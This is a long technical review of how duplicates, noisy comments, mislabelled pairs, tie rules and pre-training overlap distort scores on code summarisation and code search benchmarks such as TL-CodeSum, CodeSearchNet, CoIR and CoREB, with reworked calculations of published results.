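| PCSD | Rencos | 12.93 | 12.37 | 16.10 | 25 | 30 |

Models trained on the filtered version scored highest in all twelve cases, although it had fewer pairs than the original. The test set was the same for all three versions, so the noise in the original training data must have harmed the models. The experiment does not measure inflation, because no model was scored on the original test sets.

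Oddly, NNGen scored higher with a random subset of TL-CodeSum (27.51) than with the full training set (20.74). NNGen can only choose among stored comments, so removing a random quarter of them should not help. In the other eleven cases, the random subset did worse than the full set. The paper does not explain the difference, which also appears in its other metrics. The 70% gain in that row is therefore doubtful, and the 28% gain over the random subset is a safer figure.

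### The published percentages

Shi, Mu and colleagues summarise the experiment as average BLEU-4 gains of 27% for NNGen, 21% for NCS and 24% for Rencos. These figures are too low, apparently because they divided each gain by the filtered score instead of the original one. For NCS on PCSD, the two calculations are:

```
divided by the filtered score:   (16.48 − 11.36) / 16.48 = 31.1%
divided by the original score:   (16.48 − 11.36) / 11.36 = 45.1%
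```

The paper gives 31.1%. In the same row, it correctly reports the BLEU-1 increase from 28.14 to 37.33 as 32.7%, dividing the increase by the original score. Calculating the BLEU-4 gains the same way gives averages of 40% for NNGen, 27% for NCS and 35% for Rencos. Without the doubtful TL-CodeSum result, NNGen's average is 30%.

Percentages make some of these gains look larger than they are. Rencos gained 73% on CodeSearchNet, but that is an increase of 1.9 points, and both scores count as "almost useless" on Google's scale. Half of the twelve gains are below two points. Shi, Mu and colleagues cite a study by Roy and colleagues, with 226 annotators, which found that gains of less than two points do not guarantee better summaries. Shi, Mu and colleagues also report only one score per case, so it is unclear how much the results would vary between training runs.

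### Damaged comments probably explain most of the gain

CAT applied all its rules at once, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the harm came from copies and empty methods and how much came from damaged comments.

The defects in each dataset rule out some explanations. CodeSearchNet Java has practically no exact duplicates or empty methods, yet cleaning it raised the models' scores by 28 to 73%. Its most common defect is leftover HTML tags and web addresses. In PCSD, exact duplicates are rare, and CAT repaired far more pairs than it deleted. The gains on these two datasets must come almost entirely from better comments. Funcom and TL-CodeSum have many defects in both code and comments, so their results are harder to interpret.

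A stray tag can cost many points. One comment in CodeSearchNet is "p builds the jaspic application context p", where each "p" is left over from an HTML paragraph tag. Suppose a model has learned to add these letters and outputs this sentence, while the cleaned reference is "builds the jaspic application context":

```
BLEU = (5/7 × 4/6 × 3/5 × 2/4)^(1/4) = 0.615
```

The output with the two letters scores 61.5 against the clean reference, and without them it would score 100. If the reference still had the letters, the output with them would score 100, and the clean sentence would score only 67.0 because of the brevity penalty. A model trained on cleaned data could therefore score lower than the original model on the original test set.

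Part of the gain comes from outputs that have the same form as the cleaned references. Removing stray letters improves the comments, but it does not mean that the model understands code better. In an example from the paper, all three models trained on the original data produced "returns the value for the cell at code column index code and". After retraining on the cleaned data, they matched the reference exactly, and BLEU-4 rose from 53.32 to 100.

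*Transformer-Assisted LLM-Based Source Code Summarisation* (2026) describes fixing punctuation stuck to words in Funcom, as well as names that an earlier cleaning method had failed to split at underscores. It reports that a model trained on the corrected data performed better.

Shi, Mu and colleagues also try to identify which defects harm which models. One suggestion, that overlong comments harm NNGen most, is little more than a guess. They base it on NNGen having gained most on TL-CodeSum, where such comments are common, but the four datasets also differ in size, language and number of copies. Their explanation for the small gains on Funcom is unconvincing. They suspect that removing auto-generated methods took easy samples out of the test set, but models trained on all three versions of the data were tested on the same set, without those samples.

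### Copies in the filtered TL-CodeSum test set

CAT's filtered TL-CodeSum test set has 7,584 pairs, 1,135 more than the version from which Shi, Wang and colleagues removed exact copies. At least 1,135 of its pairs should therefore have a copy in the original training set.

A later paper, *Developer-Intent Driven Code Comment Generation* (2023), suggests that there are many more duplicates. Its model writes comments for a chosen purpose, such as explaining what a method does or how to use it. Its dataset is CAT's cleaned TL-CodeSum, minus comments with no clear purpose and minus exact duplicates in the test set. The training set lost 69 pairs and the validation set 7, but the test set lost 2,599 and shrank to 4,985. Comments with no clear purpose can explain only a few of the pairs lost from the test set, so about a third of CAT's test set must have been duplicates. CAT may have missed them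 because it compared the code in a different form.

Scores on the smaller test set are much lower. *Large Language Models are Qualified Benchmark Builders* (Yang, Mao and colleagues, 2025) reports a BLEU score of 21.55 for NCS, compared with 31.38 on CAT's version. For Rencos, *Developer-Intent Driven Code Comment Generation* reports 20.17, compared with 37.00. The papers may calculate BLEU differently, but we would expect this drop if copies had inflated CAT's scores.

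The copies could also make the gain from cleaning look too small or too large. It would look too small if CAT deleted a copy from the training set but kept the matching sample in the test set, because only the model trained on the original data would have been trained on the answer. It would look too large if the copy stayed in the training set and CAT shortened an overlong comment in both places, because the retrained model could memorise the shortened comment used in the test, while the original model had memorised the long version. The results on TL-CodeSum are therefore weaker evidence than those on CodeSearchNet and PCSD.

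### Removing only the copies

Allamanis's experiments come closest to isolating the effect of copies on a model. When he retrained without copies, most scores on copy-free test data barely changed. Removing copies from training data may therefore do little to improve a model's skill, even where removing them from the test set greatly lowers its score.

In *SantaCoder*, Ben Allal, Li and colleagues (2023) tested removing near-duplicates from pre-training data. They started with 268 GB of Python, Java and JavaScript files, from which near-duplicates had already been removed once. A stricter search removed another 20% by volume. It compared sequences of five tokens instead of single tokens and lowered the similarity threshold from 0.85 to 0.7. They then trained a 1.1-billion-parameter model on each version of the data for the same number of steps.

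The models then wrote code for HumanEval and MBPP, two collections of short programming problems with automatic tests. The table gives the estimated percentage of problems for which at least one of 100 attempts would pass.

| Language | HumanEval, before | HumanEval, after | MBPP, before | MBPP, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Java | 35 | 38 | 54 | 55 |
| JavaScript | 33 | 37 | 64 | 66 |
| Python | 36 | 37 | 67 | 71 |

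The gains are small but occur in all six comparisons. Ben Allal and colleagues had removed files containing the test problems from both versions of the training data, so the difference should not come from memorised solutions. A more likely reason is that the model spent less of its training on repeated code and more on other files. Summarisation did not improve in the same way, as the BLEU score for Python docstrings was 17.67 before cleaning and 17.65 after.

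Another filter in the same experiment made the models worse. It kept only files from GitHub repositories with at least five stars, on the assumption that popular code is better, and removed over 60% of the data. Pass rates fell by 3 to 5 percentage points. Ben Allal and colleagues do not think the smaller dataset fully explains the drop, because the model fell behind early in training.

### Choosing the best half of a cleaned dataset

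Many comments that pass CAT's rules still describe the code badly. One pair in the cleaned Funcom has the comment "Invoked AFTER the command is executed", which doesn't explain what the method does. Vitale, Mastropaolo and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Datasets for Code Summarization*, tested whether removing such pairs helps. They used SIDE, a model that rates how well a comment fits its code from −1 to 1, and made several selections by keeping only pairs rated above different cutoffs. They trained CodeT5+, a pre-trained model with 220 million parameters, on each selection and, for comparison, on a random selection the same size as the smallest one.

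They tested the models on two manually checked sets of Java methods. CoderEval has 218 usable methods, each with its original comment and one that developers rewrote. The other set, by Mastropaolo and colleagues, has 892 methods. These are the BLEU-4 scores:

| Training data | Pairs | CoderEval, original comments | CoderEval, rewritten comments | Mastropaolo set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TL-CodeSum, all | 53,597 | 11.72 | 6.41 | 6.37 |
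| SIDE at least 0.6 | 48,146 | 13.22 | 6.98 | 6.61 |
| SIDE at least 0.9 | 26,258 | 11.60 | 6.56 | 5.62 |
| Random selection | 26,258 | 10.77 | 6.12 | 5.85 |
| Funcom, all | 1,184,438 | 14.25 | 5.93 | 6.77 |
| SIDE at least 0.6 | 1,031,647 | 16.19 | 7.02 | 7.03 |
| SIDE at least 0.9 | 540,170 | 13.65 | 6.78 | 6.81 |
| Random selection | 540,170 | 13.67 | 6.88 | 5.84 |

Models trained on half the data performed about as well as models trained on all of it, whether that half was chosen at random or by the best SIDE ratings. Of 18 statistical comparisons between the random and top-rated halves, only one was significant, and its effect was negligible. Without the random half for comparison, SIDE would have looked successful, because training on its selection cut training time on Funcom from about 200 hours to 90 without clearly hurting performance.

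The milder filter, with a threshold of 0.6, gives the highest score of the four selections in every column. This may reflect a small real benefit, but none of the differences from the full training set was statistically significant. With only 218 methods, the CoderEval test could easily miss a difference of one or two points.

Vitale and colleagues conclude that the datasets contain many samples that add nothing, and *Not All Tokens Matter* (2026), a paper on more efficient training for summarisation, also interprets the result as a sign of redundancy. The redundancy in Funcom can't consist mainly of exact copies, because CAT found hardly any. It more likely comes from similar methods and stock phrases. CodeT5+ was also pretrained on a lot of code and comments, so it may need fewer examples than a model trained from scratch.

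### Adding noise on purpose

In *MANTRA*, Zhao, Fard and Wu (2025) did the opposite and damaged a training set. They replaced 5, 10 or 15% of the training comments in the Python part of CodeSearchNet with the same number of random tokens, and left the test set unchanged. The last column of the table shows the effect of their countermeasure, also called MANTRA.

| Model | No added noise | 5% | 10% | 15% | 15%, with MANTRA |
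|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeBERT | 18.24 | 18.19 | 18.01 | 17.69 | 18.14 |
| CodeT5+ | 17.71 | 17.25 | 17.05 | 16.86 | 17.77 |
| StarCoder2-7B | 14.66 | 14.03 | 13.84 | 13.60 | 14.49 |
| CodeLlama-7B | 14.82 | 12.51 | 11.48 | 11.45 | 11.24 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 10.94 | 6.66 | 3.02 | 2.66 | 9.51 |

At 15% noise, CodeBERT lost 3% of its BLEU-4 score and Qwen2.5-Coder lost 76%. The three models with about 7 billion parameters lost more than the two small ones, but their size may not be the reason. Because of limited computing power, Zhao and colleagues trained the larger models on only 10,000 samples and adjusted only a small set of added parameters, while they trained the small models in full. Random tokens are also more severe than most defects CAT finds, since a comment with a stray tag still describes the code.

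MANTRA identifies bad samples by their loss, which measures how far the model's predictions are from the training comment. Random comments are hard to learn, so their loss stays high. For CodeBERT with 5% noise, the average loss of the damaged samples fell from 5.36 to 4.00 over ten passes through the data, while that of the other samples fell from 4.86 to 2.05. After three passes, MANTRA starts dropping samples whose loss remains high. The paper states that this improved every model, but CodeLlama's summarisation scores were lower with MANTRA at all four noise levels.

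A filter that removes samples with high loss would probably not remove copies. A model trains on a repeated sample more often than on others and learns it faster, so its loss on that sample should be low.

### Replacing the comments

Yang, Mao and colleagues left the code in CodeSearchNet unchanged and had GPT-3.5 Turbo rewrite about 2 million comments. They pre-trained CodeT5 once with the original comments and once with the new ones, then fine-tuned both models on the same tasks. Any copies or empty methods were in both training sets, so this experiment isolates the effect of the comments better than CAT's experiment does.

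| Task | Measure | Original comments | New comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing Java from a description | BLEU | 38.52 | 40.91 |
| Writing Java from a description | exact matches (%) | 22.00 | 22.10 |
| Translating Java to Python | BLEU | 51.29 | 56.72 |
| Translating Python to Java | BLEU | 56.82 | 59.92 |
| Repairing short methods | exact matches (%) | 21.41 | 21.24 |
| Detecting code with the same function | F1 | 0.946 | 0.943 |

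The new comments helped with writing and translating code, but not with repairing it or comparing its function. In summarisation, the average similarity in meaning between the model's summaries and the reference summaries rose only from 0.594 to 0.600. It rose to 0.782 when the model was also fine-tuned on GPT-3.5's comments. But GPT-3.5 also wrote the reference summaries, so a model that had learned to write like GPT-3.5 had an advantage.

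BLEU has the opposite bias, because its references are usually the programmers' comments. Yang, Mao and colleagues had students rate comments on 357 methods from the TL-CodeSum test set on a scale from 1 to 5. GPT-4 Turbo's comments averaged 4.03, compared with 3.48 for the programmers' comments and 3.29 for those of NCS. But NCS scored 21.55 on BLEU, while GPT-4 Turbo scored 11.24. NCS had trained on the dataset and learned its wording, whereas GPT-4 Turbo had received only a short instruction. Training on a dataset can therefore raise BLEU considerably without making the comments better.

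This makes it hard to interpret the results for Code2Doc, for which Karaman and Akarsu kept only about a quarter of the functions they had collected. They trained the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 on 80% of this data and tested it on another 10%. BLEU rose from 3.02 before training to 3.91 after it. They present this relative gain of 29% as evidence that careful filtering works. But they did not train a model on unfiltered data. Doing so might have raised the score just as much, by teaching the model the usual form of a comment. A fair test would also train Llama on a random sample of all the collected functions, the same size as the filtered training set, and score both models on the same test set.

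## How copies and unsuitable queries distort code search scores

Copies can raise or lower a code search score. A query is easier when the training set contains a copy, because the model has already learned which code belongs to it, while a copy among the candidates makes the query harder because the benchmark accepts only one of two identical functions as the answer. Many of the comments used as queries also look nothing like real searches. When one team removed such comments from a training set, the mean reciprocal rank (MRR) of a 2018 model rose by 19% on average.

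### Copies in the training set and in the candidate pool

A neural search model typically turns the query and each piece of code into vectors, then ranks the code by how close its vector is to the query's. Training moves the vectors of a comment and its method closer together. If the test set contains a copy of a training method with the same comment, their vectors are already close, so the model can rank the copy first even if it has learned nothing that helps with new code.

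The formula for cross-set duplicates also applies to code search. In an invented example, if a model averages a reciprocal rank of 0.9 on queries it has seen and 0.6 on new ones, and 20% of the queries are seen, its MRR is 0.66 instead of 0.60. The studies by Allamanis and by Shi, Wang and colleagues tested completion, naming and summarisation but not search, so they do not show how much copies raise MRR in practice.

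A copy in the candidate pool has the opposite effect. Suppose the pool contains the method `countMatches` twice, from two projects, and the query is "counts how often a word occurs in a text". The benchmark counts only the copy that came with this comment as correct. A perfect model would put both copies at the top, but it has no way of knowing which one to put first. If k identical snippets fill the first k places in random order, the correct one is equally likely to be in any of them:

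```
expected reciprocal rank = (1 + 1/2 + ... + 1/k) / k
```

The expected score is 0.75 for two identical copies, 0.61 for three and 0.29 for ten. For a getter that is identical in fifty classes, it would be 0.09. If 20% of the queries have exactly one duplicate of the correct answer in the pool, no model can be expected to score above 0.95.

A duplicate lowers the score much less when the correct snippet ranks further down the list. If four other snippets rank above the two copies, the expected reciprocal rank is (1/5 + 1/6) / 2, or 0.18, compared with 0.20 without the duplicate. Copies in the pool therefore lower a good model's score more than a weak model's, which narrows the gap between them.

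Both effects can apply to the same query. If a method occurs once in the training set and twice in the pool, a model that has memorised it will still average only 0.75.

Copies of wrong answers also matter, because they can raise the score in a pool of fixed size. Suppose two different wrong snippets each have a 20% chance of ranking above the correct one, independently of each other. The expected reciprocal rank is then 0.64 × 1 + 0.32 × 1/2 + 0.04 × 1/3, or 0.81. If the two are copies of each other, they rank above the correct snippet together or not at all, and the expected reciprocal rank rises to 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 1/3, or 0.87.

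CoREB, a code search benchmark that Xue and colleagues published in 2026, contains an extreme case. In one task, the query is a program, and the model has to find a translation of it into another programming language. The search pool also contains the query program, and every model ranked it first, although only translations count as correct. This would have limited every model's score to at most 0.5 on each of these queries, so Xue and colleagues remove the query program from each ranking before calculating the scores.

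### Rules for ties

A model normally gives identical snippets identical scores, and the evaluation program then needs a rule for ranking them. There are four common rules:

| Rule | Rank of the correct snippet | Reciprocal rank, two copies | Three copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimistic | 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Random order | anywhere from 1 to k | 0.75 on average | 0.61 on average |
| Average rank | (k + 1) / 2 | 0.67 | 0.50 |
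| Pessimistic | k | 0.50 | 0.33 |

PyKEEN, a software library for knowledge graph models, calculates the best, worst and average ranks for tied results. Keras's *MeanReciprocalRank* metric shuffles ties by default. Using the average rank gives a lower score than shuffling does on average, because the reciprocal of an average rank is smaller than the average of the reciprocals.

The choice of rule can decide whether a copy raises or lowers the score. Suppose a pool contains the correct snippet and one other, which has a 20% chance of ranking first. The expected reciprocal rank is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 1/2, or 0.9. Replacing the other snippet with a copy of the correct one raises this to 1 under the optimistic rule, because a copy can never outrank the original. Under the other three rules, it falls to 0.75, 0.67 or 0.5. However, the optimistic rule has a serious flaw, because it would give a perfect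 MRR to a model that scored every snippet the same.

Tie rules affect only exact duplicates. A near-duplicate with one renamed variable gets a slightly different score, so there is no tie to break. If the difference is unrelated to the query, the order is effectively random and the expected value is about 0.75 under any tie rule.

The official CodeSearchNet leaderboard avoids ties. According to its submission guide, which GitHub published in the repository's *Initial commit*, entrants submit a file of results and the order of the rows sets the ranking, so whoever creates the file has already broken any ties. The leaderboard also uses normalised discounted cumulative gain (nDCG), which allows for several relevant results, instead of MRR. It calculates nDCG on 99 queries for which people rated the results.

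The MRR scores in papers come from separate programs, which do need a tie rule. Many of these programs find the correct snippet's rank by comparing its score with each candidate's, so the rule depends on whether the comparison uses > or ≥. Counting only higher scores and adding 1 is optimistic, while counting every score at least as high, including the correct snippet's own, is pessimistic. The difference should be negligible for CodeSearchNet's Java data, which has almost no exact duplicates, but it could be large for TL-CodeSum.

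### A smaller pool gives a higher score

Khan and Yu (2024), in *Approaching Code Search for Python as a Translation Retrieval Problem*, tested one model on CodeSearchNet's Python data with two pool sizes. They first divided the test set into groups of 1,000 pairs and searched only within each group. They then searched all 22,176 functions for every query. The MRR was 0.919 with the small pools and 0.762 with the large one. They also list scores for three earlier models:

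| Model | 1,000 candidates | Whole test set |
|---|---|---|
| Khan and Yu's model | 0.919 | 0.762 |
| GraphCodeBERT | 0.879 | 0.692 |
| CodeBERT | 0.869 | 0.672 |
| RoBERTa | 0.809 | 0.610 |

The models rank in the same order in both columns, but the gap between the first and the last grows from 0.11 to 0.15. The scores of the three earlier models come from other papers, which may have prepared the data differently.

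The score drops because the full pool contains more competing functions. If one in every thousand functions matches a query better than the correct one does, about one function will rank above the correct one in a pool of 1,000, and about 22 will in the full pool. The correct function's rank then falls from 2 to 23, and its reciprocal rank from 0.5 to 0.04. The larger pool doesn't affect queries for which the correct function is the best match.

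Correct functions ranked second or third also add to the MRR, so Khan and Yu are wrong to interpret an MRR of 0.919 as meaning that the correct function comes first 91.9% of the time. With the full pool, it came first for 69% of their queries, while the MRR was 0.762.

Khan and Yu also tested the model on Lu and colleagues' version of the data, which has neutral names. The MRR was only 0.597, even though the pool of 19,113 functions is slightly smaller than the full one. For this model, going from 1,000 candidates to the full pool lowered the MRR by 0.157, and going from the full pool to neutral names lowered it by another 0.165. The second figure is less certain, because Lu and colleagues also filtered the data and Khan and Yu retrained the model for it.

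Deduplication shrinks the pool of candidates, which can raise the score by itself. Between Khan and Yu's two pool sizes, the MRR fell by an average of 0.035 each time the pool doubled. At that rate, removing 26% of the candidates, the share of exact copies in TL-CodeSum's test set, would raise the MRR by about 0.015 even if none of the removed snippets were copies. This is a rough estimate, since the MRR may not fall by the same amount with each doubling.

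A fair comparison keeps both candidate pools the same size, either by replacing each removed copy with a new snippet or by removing the same number of random snippets from the original pool. It should also use the same queries for both pools, because queries for copied methods may be easier or harder than the rest.

### Comments that nobody would search for

GitHub's *Introducing the CodeSearchNet challenge* (2019) described the pairs of code and comments as "not directly related to code search" but suitable for training search models. *On the Importance of Building High-quality Training Datasets for Neural Code Search* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2022) examined 394,471 comments from the Java training set and found that over a third have features that rarely occur in real queries.

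To find such features, they read a sample of 1% of the comments. They then wrote eight rules, which either delete part of a comment or discard the whole pair:

| Feature | What the rule does | Comments affected |
|---|---|---|
| HTML tags | deletes the tags, keeps the text inside | 32,989 |
| Parentheses | deletes them and their contents | 19,305 |
| Javadoc tags, such as `{@link Support}` | discards the pair | 47,106 |
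| Web addresses | discards the pair | 640 |
| Languages other than English | discards the pair | 6,503 |
| No English letters, such as a row of equals signs | discards the pair | 39,032 |
| Question mark at the end | discards the pair | 516 |
| Two words or fewer | discards the pair | 15,186 |

The rules discarded about 109,000 pairs, but they make some mistakes. For example, they reject "quick sort", a common query, because it has only two words. Rules like these also cannot catch well-formed sentences with the wrong kind of content, such as "Use of this property requires Java 6".

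Sun and colleagues therefore added a second filter, which compares the remaining comments with questions that programmers have asked:

1. Collect Java questions from the website Stack Overflow whose titles begin with "how to". Delete those words and the question mark, so that "how to convert a string to JSON" becomes "convert a string to JSON". This gave 168,779 sentences.
2. Train a variational auto-encoder on these sentences. This is a neural network that compresses a sentence into a short vector, with some random variation, and then tries to reconstruct the sentence from it.
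3. Run every comment through the network and measure the reconstruction loss, which is high if the network reproduces the comment badly. Because the network has only learned to reproduce questions, a high loss suggests that a comment is unlike a question.
4. Fit two overlapping bell curves to the losses, one for suitable comments and one for unsuitable ones, and discard the comments that belong to the second.

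The last step, which replaces a fixed cutoff, kept 67.3% of the comments that had passed the rules. This left 192,031 pairs, just under half of the original training set.

Sun and colleagues trained two search models, DeepCS and CARLCS, on the original data, the filtered data and a random subset as large as the filtered data. They tested both models on three unfiltered sets of queries with hand-checked answers. Each query had 999 wrong candidates. The table shows the median MRR of five training runs.

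| Model | Test set | Queries | Original | Random subset | Filtered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepCS | CodeSearchNet, hand-rated | 434 | 0.407 | 0.376 | 0.512 |
| DeepCS | CosBench | 52 | 0.522 | 0.438 | 0.644 |
| DeepCS | NCSED | 287 | 0.250 | 0.210 | 0.271 |
| CARLCS | CodeSearchNet, hand-rated | 434 | 0.283 | 0.281 | 0.302 |
| CARLCS | CosBench | 52 | 0.038 | 0.012 | 0.056 |
| CARLCS | NCSED | 287 | 0.105 | 0.097 | 0.168 |

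Both models did best with the filtered data on all three test sets. DeepCS scored 26%, 23% and 8% higher than with the original data, an average of 19.2%, and 37% higher on average than with the random subset. The filters check only the comments, not whether code is copied, so better queries probably explain most of the gain. Like Shi, Mu and colleagues' summarisation experiment, this one measures harm to the models, not inflated scores.

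For DeepCS, the simple rules alone produced about 70% of the total gain. The neural filter, which produced the rest, is harder to justify, especially on NCSED, where adding it to the rules raised the MRR only from 0.265 to 0.271.

The average gain of 38.6% for CARLCS is much less reliable, because it includes CosBench, where CARLCS ranked a correct answer first for one query before the filtering and two after it. CosBench has about ten correct snippets per query. If all of them were in the pool, a random order would give an MRR of about 0.046, so CARLCS may have done no better than chance both before and after the filtering.

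The scores also depend on small candidate pools. CosBench and NCSED originally had over four million candidates each, but Sun and colleagues cut them to 999 per query because the models would have scored too low to compare. The test queries and the sentences that trained the filter both come largely from Stack Overflow, so the gain might be smaller for queries in a different style, such as a few keywords typed into a company's internal search tool.

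Two programmers rated samples of the comments from 0 to 2 for how likely someone would be to use them as a search query. Filtering reduced the share rated 0 from 79% to 59% and raised the average rating from 0.27 to 0.61. These ratings look low partly because the raters were strict. They gave question titles from StaQC, a dataset collected from Stack Overflow, an average of only 0.80. Even so, far more CodeSearchNet comments seem to make poor queries than the third that the rules can recognise.

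### CoIR inherits these problems

Newer benchmarks often reuse older datasets. CoIR, a widely used benchmark from 2024, combines ten of them, and according to Xue and colleagues, CodeSearchNet and datasets derived from it make up over 85% of its corpus. They examined all ten datasets and criticise each one:

| Dataset in CoIR | Objection |
|---|---|
| CodeSearchNet | the queries are the functions' own comments |
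| CodeSearchNet-CCR | the query is the first part of a function, cut at a random point, and the answer is the rest |
| CoSQA | about half the queries have the wrong code as their answer |
| CodeFeedback-MT | the query is a whole conversation, which often already contains complete solutions |
| CodeFeedback-ST | a language model wrote both queries and answers, and some answers contain no code |
| Synthetic Text2SQL | the query lists table and column names that recur word for word in the answer |
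| StackOverflow QA | only about 0.15% of the queries contain code |
| APPS | Python only, with no quality control |
| CodeTransOcean (two datasets) | only 180 to 446 test queries |

Three of these objections concern text that the query shares with its answer, which a search for duplicate samples would not find. CodeSearchNet-CCR splits each function into two parts and gives both the function's name as a title, so a program can match many of them by name alone. In CodeFeedback-MT, a model can look for the answer that most resembles the solutions earlier in the conversation. BM25, a standard keyword search, already scores highly on Synthetic Text2SQL. A high score on these datasets is therefore weak evidence that a model can find code from a description.

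The objection to StackOverflow QA is less convincing as stated, because it is normal for a code search query to contain no code. The proportion of answers that contain code would be more informative.

### Mismatched pairs in CoSQA

CoSQA, the only dataset in CoIR with human labels, pairs queries from the search engine Bing with Python functions from CodeSearchNet. Xue and colleagues write that "around 51% of queries are paired with mismatching code", quoting *CoSQA+*, a paper by Gong and colleagues on a successor to the dataset.

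They also checked 80 test pairs by hand and found that 37.5% were clearly wrong, 22.5% were weak matches and 40% were reasonable. The 51% figure lies between the 37.5% that were clearly wrong and the 60% that were either wrong or weak, so the two checks roughly agree but may not have used the same standard.

Among the errors they list, the query "python check file is readonly" is paired with a function that checks whether a file can be read. Another query asks how to convert seconds to a time, but its answer converts a time to seconds. In both cases, the code shares words with the query but does something else. A model that matches words will rank these functions highly and get full marks, while a model that understands what the code does may rank them lower and lose points. If half the labels in a test are like this, a worse search model could even get a higher score.

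### One correct answer per query

All ten datasets in CoIR have exactly one correct answer labeled per query, so a second function that does the job equally well counts as wrong. Copies in the candidate pool cause this problem, but so do equivalent functions with different code, which a duplicate detector would not find.

When each query has a single correct answer, nDCG and MRR can still rank models differently, so Xue and colleagues go too far in adding that the two are then "perfectly correlated" and that the second score adds nothing. For an answer at rank r, the reciprocal rank is 1/r and nDCG is 1/log2(r + 1). Both depend only on the rank, but nDCG falls more slowly. Suppose one model ranks the correct answers to two queries 1st and 100th, and another ranks both 2nd. The first model has the higher MRR (0.505 to 0.500), but the second has the higher nDCG (0.63 to 0.58).

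### Labels from executed tests

CoREB uses software tests instead of human judgement. Xue and colleagues took 342 problems from programming contests and reworded them to make memorised solutions less useful. They had two language models, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5, write solutions in five programming languages, then ran each solution against the problem's tests. Of the 3,414 solutions, 1,065 passed every test.

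When the query is a problem description, solutions to that problem that passed all the tests have a relevance of 2. Failed solutions to the same problem have a relevance of 1, as do some correct solutions in a language other than the one requested. All other candidates are unlabeled. Of these queries, 68% have at least two correct solutions, and the model no longer loses credit for ranking one equally good solution above another.

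Only a relevance of 2 earns points, so a failed solution, labelled 1, scores the same as an unrelated program. Xue and colleagues used the extra label for a separate measurement. Among queries with both failed and correct solutions in the top ten, they counted how often a failed solution ranked above the best correct one. This happened in more than 55% of cases for every model they tested, and in 64% for Google's Gemini Embedding 2, which had the highest overall score. If the top ten contained two failed solutions and one correct one, a random order would put a failed one above the correct one 67% of the time. The models' rankings seem to reflect which problem a program was written to solve, but hardly whether it solves it.

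*CoQuIR* (Geng, Cai and colleagues, 2025) measured this more directly. Its benchmark pairs queries with good and flawed code, such as a function before and after a bug fix, and counts how often a model scores the good version higher. Even the best models often failed to tell the two versions apart.

Tests make labels more reliable for the solutions that CoREB includes, but short queries remain a problem. When the query was a summary of the problem, the models' average nDCG over the top ten results ranged from 0.45 to 0.58. With search phrases of about 19 tokens, it fell to between 0 and 0.015. Xue and colleagues conclude that current models can't handle short queries. But a random order of the 1,744 programs would score about 0.003, so several models did no better than chance, which is surprising given their scores with summaries. The labels may explain part of the drop. A short phrase that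 names an algorithm could fit solutions to many of the problems, while CoREB accepts only solutions to the problem the phrase came from. The top results would have to be checked by hand to find out how many of the supposed errors are reasonable answers.

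## Benchmark samples in the pre-training data of language models

A language model may have seen a benchmark's test samples during pre-training, even if the benchmark's own training set contains no copies of them. Most models learn from a large collection of public code, and benchmark makers took their samples from the same code. On the overlapping samples, experiments have found gains of up to about two points of BLEU in summarisation and about 0.01 MRR in code search, far less than the gains from copies in a benchmark's own training set. But these experiments used small or older models, and overlap is hard to measure in newer ones because few developers publish their pre-training data.

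A language model may have been pre-trained on a benchmark's test samples even if the benchmark's makers deleted every copy of them from the training set and split the data by project. For example, if the test set contains the method `countMatches` and the model was pre-trained on the original file from GitHub, its pre-training data included the method directly below its comment. Finding this overlap requires searching the pre-training data, because comparing the benchmark's own sets cannot reveal it.

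### Overlap between CodeSearchNet and other datasets

CodeSearchNet is both a benchmark and a common source of pre-training data. CodeBERT, GraphCodeBERT, CodeT5 and UniXcoder were all pre-trained on it. *On Inter-dataset Code Duplication and Data Leakage in Large Language Models* (Hernández López, Chen and colleagues, 2024) counts the samples from five other datasets that have at least one near-duplicate among CodeSearchNet's Java and Python functions. It uses Allamanis's near-duplicate detector with his thresholds.

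| Dataset | Task | Samples with a match (%) | Test samples with a match (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeTrans | translating Java to C# | 22.8 | 22.4 |
| Python-150 | summarisation and search | 15.0 | 14.8 |
| TL-CodeSum | summarisation | 13.8 | 13.6 |
| Funcom | summarisation | under 5 | not given |
| BigCloneBench | detecting code with the same function | under 5 | not given |

Python-150 is a version of Miceli Barone and Sennrich's corpus. Funcom probably overlaps less because LeClair and colleagues took its methods from an older archive and added no newer GitHub projects. Removing near-duplicates within CodeSearchNet does not affect its overlap with other datasets.

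The true shares may be higher. If Allamanis's detector skipped short code here as well, it counted every short method as new.

### Pre-training with and without the copies

To measure the effect on scores, Hernández López and colleagues pre-trained small models from scratch in two versions. Both versions learned from the same 100,000 CodeSearchNet functions. The exposed version also learned from the 29,000 functions that overlap with the other datasets, and the unexposed version from 29,000 that do not. The researchers then fine-tuned both versions (trained them further) on each benchmark's training set, after removing any copies of test samples from it. Finally, they scored both versions on the same test samples, all of which have a copy in CodeSearchNet, so easier samples cannot explain a difference in scores.

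They fine-tuned the models in three ways. Full fine-tuning changes all of a model's parameters. LoRA leaves them unchanged and trains small added matrices, and prefix tuning trains a few added vectors that influence each layer. Each cell in the table gives the scores of the unexposed and exposed versions, in that order, averaged over ten runs.

| Task | Measure | Full fine-tuning | LoRA | Prefix tuning |
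|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summarising Java (TL-CodeSum) | BLEU | 17.55 → 18.80 | 13.86 → 14.61 | 13.15 → 14.10 |
| Summarising Python | BLEU | 19.06 → 19.23 | 16.98 → 17.84 | 16.02 → 17.21 |
| Searching Python | MRR | 0.783 → 0.790 | 0.766 → 0.778 | 0.739 → 0.751 |
| Translating Java to C# | BLEU | 87.41 → 87.56 | 82.25 → 83.21 | 58.77 → 70.02 |

The exposed version scored higher in all twelve comparisons. The difference was statistically significant for every task with LoRA and prefix tuning, but only for Java summarisation and Python search with full fine-tuning. Hernández López and colleagues suggest that full fine-tuning overwrites part of what a model memorised in pre-training, while LoRA and prefix tuning preserve it.

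The effect on a published score would be smaller, because only some of the test samples overlap. For TL-CodeSum with full fine-tuning, the effect would be 0.136 × 1.25, or 0.17 points of BLEU. By comparison, exact copies in TL-CodeSum's own training set raised NCS's score by 17 points.

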